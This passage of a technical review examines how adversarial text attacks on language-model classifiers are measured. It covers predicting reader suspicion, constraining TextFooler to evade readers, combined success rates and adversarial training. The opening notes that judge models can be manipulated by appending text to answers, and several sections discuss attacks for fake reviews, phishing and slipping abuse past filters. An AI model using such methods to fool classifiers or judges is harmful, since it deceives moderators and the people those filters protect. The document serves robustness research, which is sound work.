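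People can also manipulate these judges. Li and colleagues tested 15 kinds of attack on judge models and found that adding text to a poor answer could raise its score. How easily this worked depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

### Predicting readers' suspicion

Unlike these programs, the models that Tonni and colleagues trained directly predict their readers' five-point suspicion ratings. They first checked whether existing similarity scores could predict the ratings. They computed 11 scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, between the altered sentences and their originals, and found correlations with the ratings between −0.14 and 0.02. A sentence that stays close to its original can therefore still arouse suspicion.

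The models had two kinds of input. One was the sentence, which a language model such as BERT processed. The other was a list of 322 numbers:

| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Share of words changed | 1 |
| Average of the sentence's word vectors | 300 |
| Output of the two detectors of altered text | 18 |
| Scores from two grammar checkers | 2 |
| GPT-4's suspicion score | 1 |

The first of these is available only to someone who has the original text, such as the person running the attack. A moderator reading a single review could not supply it.

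About 2,700 sentences with one rating each were used for training and tuning, and the 315 with three ratings each were used for the final test. The table shows the variant with the highest correlation for each kind of input. The error is the root mean square error, in points on the five-point scale.

| Input | Model | Correlation with readers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | BERT | 0.396 | 1.311 |
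| Numbers only | Random forest | 0.456 | 1.235 |
| Average of those two predictions | Both | 0.515 | 1.125 |
| Sentence and numbers in one network | BERT | 0.301 | 1.219 |

Averaging two separate predictions worked better than giving one network all the information. But the best predictor's correlation with the ratings was only 0.515, so it accounts for about a quarter of their variation. The ratings in the whole study have a standard deviation of about 1.29, so always guessing the average would give an error of roughly that size. The best predictor's error was about 13 per cent smaller. Much of the remaining error must come from the readers, who often disagreed about the same sentence.

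Less noisy ratings may be easier to predict. On Morris and colleagues' 200 sentences, each with ten yes-or-no votes, models that used only the text reached correlations between 0.495 and 0.594. The test set had only 36 sentences, so the true figures could easily be 0.2 higher or lower.

Accuracy also varied with the attack. The best predictor's correlation with readers' ratings was 0.50 for original sentences and 0.49 for misspelled ones, but 0.37 for TextFooler, 0.22 for the genetic attack and 0.15 for BAE. Each figure is based on 63 sentences and is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. Still, the predictor seems weakest on BAE, whose sentences readers found most suspicious and disagreed about most. A predictor trained only on ratings of original sentences did better overall (0.30) than one trained on any single attack (0.15 to 0.22). Tonni and colleagues therefore suggest that collecting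 more ratings of ordinary human writing might improve such predictors. This is plausible, because readers may find much the same things odd in genuine and altered sentences.

### When the score becomes a constraint

An automatic score can help attackers as well as testers, because a program can compute it after every edit. Tonni and colleagues added their best predictor to TextFooler and accepted only edits that kept the predicted suspicion below 2.5. Of the test sentences that TextFooler had already altered, 61 had predicted scores above 2.5, and the constrained attack found less suspicious versions of 42 of them. The paper gives this share as 80.3 per cent, but 42 out of 61 is 69 per cent. Tonni and colleagues then excluded versions that the predictor rated as implausibly natural compared with the original, leaving 23.

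New readers then chose which of the two versions of each sentence looked more human. In 18 of the 23 cases, at least three of five readers chose the constrained version. In a separate survey, the average suspicion rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26. The predictor had therefore learned something about readers, despite its modest correlation. In one sentence, TextFooler replaced the reviewer's word "skirmishes" with "intermingled", so the sentence began "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators". The constrained attack used "struggles" instead, and all five readers preferred its version.

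But the improvement was smaller than the predictor indicated. Among the sentences that could be improved, the predicted score fell by 0.63 on average, while readers' ratings fell by 0.35. The two averages cover different sets of sentences, so they are not strictly comparable, but a shortfall is likely because choosing the edit with the lowest predicted score favours edits that the predictor scores too low. Suppose an attack can choose among 100 edits that readers would find equally suspicious, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chosen edit will, on average, look about 1.25 points better than it is.

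One of the 23 sentences shows such a misjudgement. The original review complained that a director managed to "make chan's action sequences boring". TextFooler changed "boring" to "uninspiring", which the predictor scored at 3.17. The constrained attack changed it to "tedium", which is ungrammatical, and the predictor scored that at 2.38, lower than the original's 2.51. Readers preferred "uninspiring" by three votes to two.

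The same problem affects perplexity and grammar checks. The search in *LBA* favours candidates with a good combined score, which weights the number of changed words at 0.50, similarity of meaning at 0.25, LanguageTool's error count at 0.15 and GPT-2's perplexity at 0.10. The paper then reports all four as evidence that LBA's examples are better than those of other attacks. In its tuning experiments on single review sentences, LBA's perplexity was 207 with the chosen weights, 189 with weights that favoured fluency and 252 with weights that favoured similarity. Three of the four rival attacks scored between 229 and 243 with the same query budget, so LBA would have scored worse than those three with the weights that favoured similarity.

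Low perplexity is a fair description of LBA's output, but it is not an independent test of naturalness, because the attack searched for text with low perplexity. Similarity scores likewise stop being an independent test of meaning when an attack searches for texts that satisfy them. Liu and colleagues recognised this problem in their own attack, which directly minimises the number of changed words and maximises similarity, so they also measured grammar, perplexity and human ratings, none of which had guided the search. LBA's search did not use GPT-4o's verdicts, so they are better evidence of the quality of its long film reviews than GPT-2's perplexity.

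## Combining the measures into one robustness result

An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a tester who wants a single result must first decide which measures to include. Researchers have argued most about whether altered text must go unnoticed.

### Whether altered text must go unnoticed

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that they often don't need to be. Someone trying to get an offensive message past a filter needs readers to understand it but has no reason to care whether it looks odd. The paper compares two altered versions of one offensive comment. The PWWS synonym attack changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which made the comment nearly meaningless. The version modelled on real users put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end, which left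 the comment readable. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore give first priority to the success rate, validity and a low number of queries, and second priority to small changes, good grammar and low perplexity.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that text meant for human readers must also seem natural. A phishing email in awkward English may pass the spam filter but fail to convince the recipient. In their fake news example, an altered story got past a detector but mentioned a "Donald Hobo". Tonni and colleagues add the example of fake reviews and point out that security courses teach people to look for errors in suspicious emails.

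The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the use. They still differ over hate speech, which Dyrmishi and colleagues include among the texts that must seem natural. But Dyrmishi's team asked survey participants whether a computer had altered a text. A swear word with a space in it is plainly disguised, and most readers would probably assume that a person did it. A change can therefore be obvious without making a text unnatural in the survey's sense.

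| Use of the altered text | What must be good | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse past a filter | Success rate, validity, number of queries | Size of the change, grammar |
| Fake reviews and phishing | Success rate, validity, suspicion | Closeness to an original that readers never see |
| Testing a model on users' typing errors | Validity, realistic kinds and frequencies of error | Whether the errors are visible |
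| Extra training examples | Correct labels, protection against new attacks | Disputed |

### A combined figure for TextFooler

A fake review has to fool the classifier, keep its opinion and avoid suspicion. For TextFooler, published experiments supply a rate for each. Morris and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.6 per cent against BERT on film-review sentences. In the 378-reader survey, people gave 85.9 per cent of TextFooler's texts the correct label and did not suspect 38.5 per cent of them. Multiplying the three gives

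0.866 × 0.859 × 0.385 = 0.286

or about 29 usable fakes from every 100 reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

This example illustrates the arithmetic but does not estimate TextFooler's real rate, because the figures come from different experiments. The survey used another classifier and three collections of reviews, and deliberately included many heavily altered texts. The result also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues recorded success rates for TextFooler between 0.1 and 23.9 per cent on ten datasets for security tasks such as detecting spam, abuse and fake news. If we used their rate of 10.4 per cent for offensive tweets and assumed the same reactions from readers, the product would be about 3 per cent.

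Multiplying the rates also assumes that validity and suspicion are independent, but one badly chosen word can both obscure the opinion and look odd. However the two are related, between 24.4 per cent (85.9 + 38.5 − 100) and 38.5 per cent of the successful texts pass both reader tests. The combined figure could therefore be from 21 to 33 per cent, even if all three rates were exactly right.

Readers also mislabelled 11.2 per cent of the unaltered reviews and suspected 21.4 per cent of them. By the same multiplication, only about 70 per cent of the originals would pass both reader tests, compared with 33 per cent of TextFooler's texts. An attack with TextFooler's success rate and undetectable changes would therefore score 60 per cent, not 86.6, so anyone who sees only the 29 per cent will overestimate how much damage the alterations did.

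### Counting the texts that pass every test

A tester can avoid the multiplication by giving every altered text all the tests and counting those that pass them together:

joint success rate = (texts that fool the model, keep their label and escape suspicion) / R

where R is the number of texts the model originally classified correctly. The same readers should judge unaltered texts, and the tester should report how many of those pass both reader tests.

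In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) filtered altered texts in this cumulative way. They ran 25 attack variants against three classifiers that detect toxic comments. To pass, an altered comment had to be grammatical, remain toxic and read like something a person could have written, with internet slang allowed.

| Step | Comments left |
|---|---|
| All attack output | 936,742 |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 |
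| Grammar checker | 425,048 |
| Classifier for naturalness | 401,782 |
| Two language models checking toxicity | 264,672 |

Of the output, 28 per cent passed, or 56 per cent of the unique comments. Both percentages cover only what the attacks produced, so they don't measure how often the attacks produced nothing.

People then checked 200 comments from each stage. The share they judged toxic rose from 88.5 per cent in the raw output to 94.2 per cent in the final set, and the share they judged natural rose from 79.6 to 86.0 per cent. If the samples were typical, roughly three quarters of the 137,110 comments that the toxicity check removed were toxic and should have stayed. A joint count based on automatic filters can therefore be far too low, or too high if the filters are lenient, so the tester needs to report the filters' error rates with the count.

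### Summing up over degrees of change

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed a framework around the model being tested instead of a particular attack. It covers eight kinds of change, which they call dimensions. The character-level dimensions are typing errors, look-alike characters and misspellings that sound right. The word-level dimensions are synonyms, replacements suggested by the context, and changed word endings. The other two rearrange a sentence's syntax or add irrelevant text at the end. They tag each dimension by whether ordinary users, attackers or both would produce such text. The framework doesn't require the changes to be imperceptible, because users' errors are often noticeable.

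For each text, Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 altered versions at every degree of change. They report an average score and a worst-case score, which counts a text only if the model gets every version right.

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On film reviews, the larger one was more robust in all eight dimensions. At high degrees of change, most attacks pushed the worst-case score close to zero, so only the average still distinguished the models. Changes guided by the model's confidence lowered the average more than random changes did, but random changes lowered the worst case more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guided search altered only a few important words and so missed other failures.

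Their treatment of validity is unusual. A limit on similarity or perplexity might reject a sentence containing "takke these great leaps", although a real user could have typed it. They therefore keep all the altered texts but give more weight to lightly altered ones, which they expect to be valid more often. Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the scores from the highest degree of change to the lowest. Starting with V₁ = θ₁, each step computes

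V_t = β V_{t−1} + (1 − β) θ_t

and Vₙ is the final score. With five degrees and their setting of β = 0.5, the lowest degree has half the weight, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and the two highest a sixteenth each. If a model scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 from the highest degree to the lowest, its final score is 0.69, whereas a plain average would be 0.46.

Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses so that heavily altered texts count for more, but in the formula a smaller β makes them count for less. In the example, β = 0.2 raises the score to 0.85, and β = 0.8 lowers it to 0.40. A developer who followed the advice for a risky application would therefore make the model look more robust.

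Three annotators tested the assumption about validity on 50 successful examples of each kind at each degree. An example was valid if it kept the correct label and the meaning of the part that determined the label. The table shows the percentage of valid examples. The degree is the share of words changed or, for attackers' typing errors, the number of character edits divided by the length of the text.

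| Kind of change | Degree 0.05 | Degree 0.3 | Degree 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors by an attacker | 96 | 26 | 2 |
| Synonyms | 44 | 20 | 14 |
| Replacements suggested by the context | 46 | 32 | 6 |
| Changed word endings | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Validity usually falls as the degree of change rises, as Chen and colleagues expected, but the kind of change matters at least as much. Changing the endings of 80 per cent of the words left nearly every example valid, while changing 5 per cent of the words to synonyms made more than half of them invalid. The weighting cannot correct the synonym score, because most of the texts that models fail on are invalid even at the degree with the most weight. Chen and colleagues suggest using the annotators' results as weights in future. Removing the invalid texts before scoring would be more direct, although it would require far more annotation.

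### Pareto comparison

Liu and colleagues compared their attack, HydraText, with others on eight measures, which they kept separate: success rate, number of queries, share of words changed, similarity of meaning, added grammar errors, perplexity, and human ratings of naturalness and validity. A Pareto comparison uses such measures without combining them. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the attacks that no other dominates form the Pareto front. HydraText's search similarly keeps altered texts that no other candidate beats on both progress towards fooling the model and number of words changed, and uses similarity to break ties.

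The table gives four of the measures for attacks on BERT with single film-review sentences.

| Attack | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 57.3 | 11.3 | 0.575 | 795 |
| PWWS | 44.5 | 11.2 | 0.609 | 36 |
| TextFooler | 78.6 | 14.7 | 0.597 | 128 |
| PSO | 84.6 | 11.2 | 0.615 | 502 |
| HydraText | 86.1 | 10.8 | 0.702 | 272 |

HydraText dominates the genetic attack and PSO. TextFooler and PWWS remain on the Pareto front because they need fewer queries than HydraText. If an attacker can query the model without limit, the number of queries doesn't matter, and HydraText dominates all four attacks on the remaining measures.

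In the 378-reader survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues report that six of the nine attacks lie on the Pareto front, but they don't name the six or say which columns they compared. Three natural measures to compare are the share of texts labelled correctly, the share suspected, and the share of altered words that readers found when they knew how many there were. On these measures, the faster genetic attack dominates PSO and PWWS, and IGA dominates Kuleshov. That leaves exactly six attacks on the front, BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE, TextFooler, IGA and the faster genetic attack, because no other attack matches or beats any of them on all three.

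The number of attacks on the front depends heavily on the choice of measures. With only correct labels and suspicion, the front contains two attacks, IGA and the faster genetic attack. With all eight columns of the published results, it contains all nine. Adding measures makes it easier for an attack to be best at something, however minor. A Pareto comparison also ignores the size of a difference. BAE stays among the six because readers found 45.3 per cent of its altered words, compared with 46.3 per cent for the faster genetic attack. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance, and BAE's texts kept their label 29 percentage points less often than those of the faster genetic attack.

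### Weights, thresholds and curves

A weighted score always produces a ranking, but the ranking may depend on the weights. Suppose a tester averages the share of texts labelled correctly and the share not suspected. With equal weights, the faster genetic attack scores 68.9 and IGA 64.2. If correct labels receive more than 79 per cent of the weight, IGA scores higher. Averaging also lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. An attack that reversed the opinion in every review without arousing any suspicion would score 50 with equal weights, though none of its texts would serve the attacker's purpose.

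Thresholds prevent this by setting a limit for each measure. If at least 80 per cent of an attack's texts must keep their label and readers may suspect at most 60 per cent, only IGA and the faster genetic attack pass. TextFooler fails because readers suspected 61.5 per cent of its texts, but the extra 1.5 points could be due to chance. Thresholds work better on individual texts than on averages, because an attack can pass both limits on average while few of its texts both keep their label and avoid suspicion. Liu and colleagues apply their 25 per cent cap on changed words to each text.

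The tester might plot the joint success rate as a curve against the permitted share of changed words, or against the number of queries, so that readers can look up the result at the limit that suits their use. If the curves of two models cross, neither model is more robust in general. A weighted average over the curve, such as the one in the 2023 framework, would hide the crossing.

### Whether training examples need to be realistic

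Zhang and colleagues accept texts with obvious spelling and grammar errors only when they are used to strengthen a model through training. Chen and colleagues, in contrast, say that training may require high-quality examples with small changes.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested how much the realism of altered training texts affects a model's robustness. They trained a small version of BERT for one round on ordinary texts and four on altered ones. The altered texts came either from DeepWordBug, whose misspellings (such as "pKorly" for "poorly") they classed as unrealistic, or from TextFooler, which they classed as realistic. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and PWWS. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, on the texts these attacks produced.

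| Texts | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News stories | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News stories | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

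Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped every time, but always less than training on TextFooler's examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the largest gap as 16.94 points, for tweets attacked with PWWS, but the gap for tweets attacked with TextFooler is 24.01 points. Training on up to four times as many misspelled texts did not close the gap. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on ordinary tweets, by 3.9 points with DeepWordBug and 2.6 with TextFooler.

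The experiment shows that DeepWordBug's misspellings are a poor substitute for TextFooler's examples in training, but it does not show that realism is the reason. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words with synonyms, so training on one may help against the other because the attacks are similar. The label "realistic" is also doubtful. The researchers based it on the four linguistic constraints and a check with LanguageTool, which filtered out 87.4 per cent of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.31 per cent of TextFooler's. In the later survey, readers suspected most of TextFooler's texts. DeepWordBug may be the more realistic of the two for a filter that faces deliberate misspellings. The study did not test whether training on TextFooler protects against them.

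*TaeBench* offers a cleaner comparison because its filtered and unfiltered examples come from the same attacks. Zhu and colleagues trained two toxicity classifiers on each set and attacked them with filtered examples. For one classifier, the attack success rate fell from 75.0 per cent to 16.6 with unfiltered training examples and 14.6 with filtered ones. For the other, it fell from 54.3 per cent to 22.9 with unfiltered examples and 23.3 with filtered ones. Filtering made little difference to how well training protected the classifiers. However, the unfiltered examples were already mostly toxic and natural, so the test is weak evidence about training on very poor ones.

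Both kinds of training made the classifier mistake more altered harmless comments for toxic ones, an error that the attack success rate does not measure. On a set of such comments chosen to cause this mistake, the error rate rose from 56.4 per cent for the first classifier to 76.3 per cent after training with unfiltered examples and 75.1 per cent with filtered ones. Training with a balanced mixture that included altered harmless comments brought the rate down to 53.0 per cent, while attacks with toxic comments succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time. The mix of labels in the training data seems to have mattered more than whether the examples were filtered.

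### What a complete report states

A reader can judge a robustness result, or compare it with another, only if the report gives the following details.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the test, and any cleaning of the text before the model reads it |
| Perturbations | Task and source texts, kinds and sizes of change, and who would plausibly make them |
| Search | Constraints, number of queries allowed, and whether the attacker sees confidence scores or only decisions |
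| Sensitivity | Clean accuracy, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and average and worst-case results |
| Validity | Share of altered texts to which people give the original's correct label |
| Perceptibility | What readers noticed, and whether they could see the original |
| Naturalness | Share of texts suspected, with any automatic scores that guided the search marked as such |
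| Baselines | The model's variation on repeated runs, and readers' errors and suspicions on unaltered texts |
| Uncertainty | Numbers of texts, readers and runs, with confidence intervals |
| Joint result | Share of texts that pass every test the intended use requires |

The joint result needs a stated use, because different uses require different tests. Abusive text may only have to get past a filter, while a phishing email must also convince its recipient. If the tester also publishes the verdicts on each text, someone with another use in mind can drop or tighten the suspicion test and recount the texts that pass. Separate averages don't allow this, as the range of 21 to 33 per cent for TextFooler showed.
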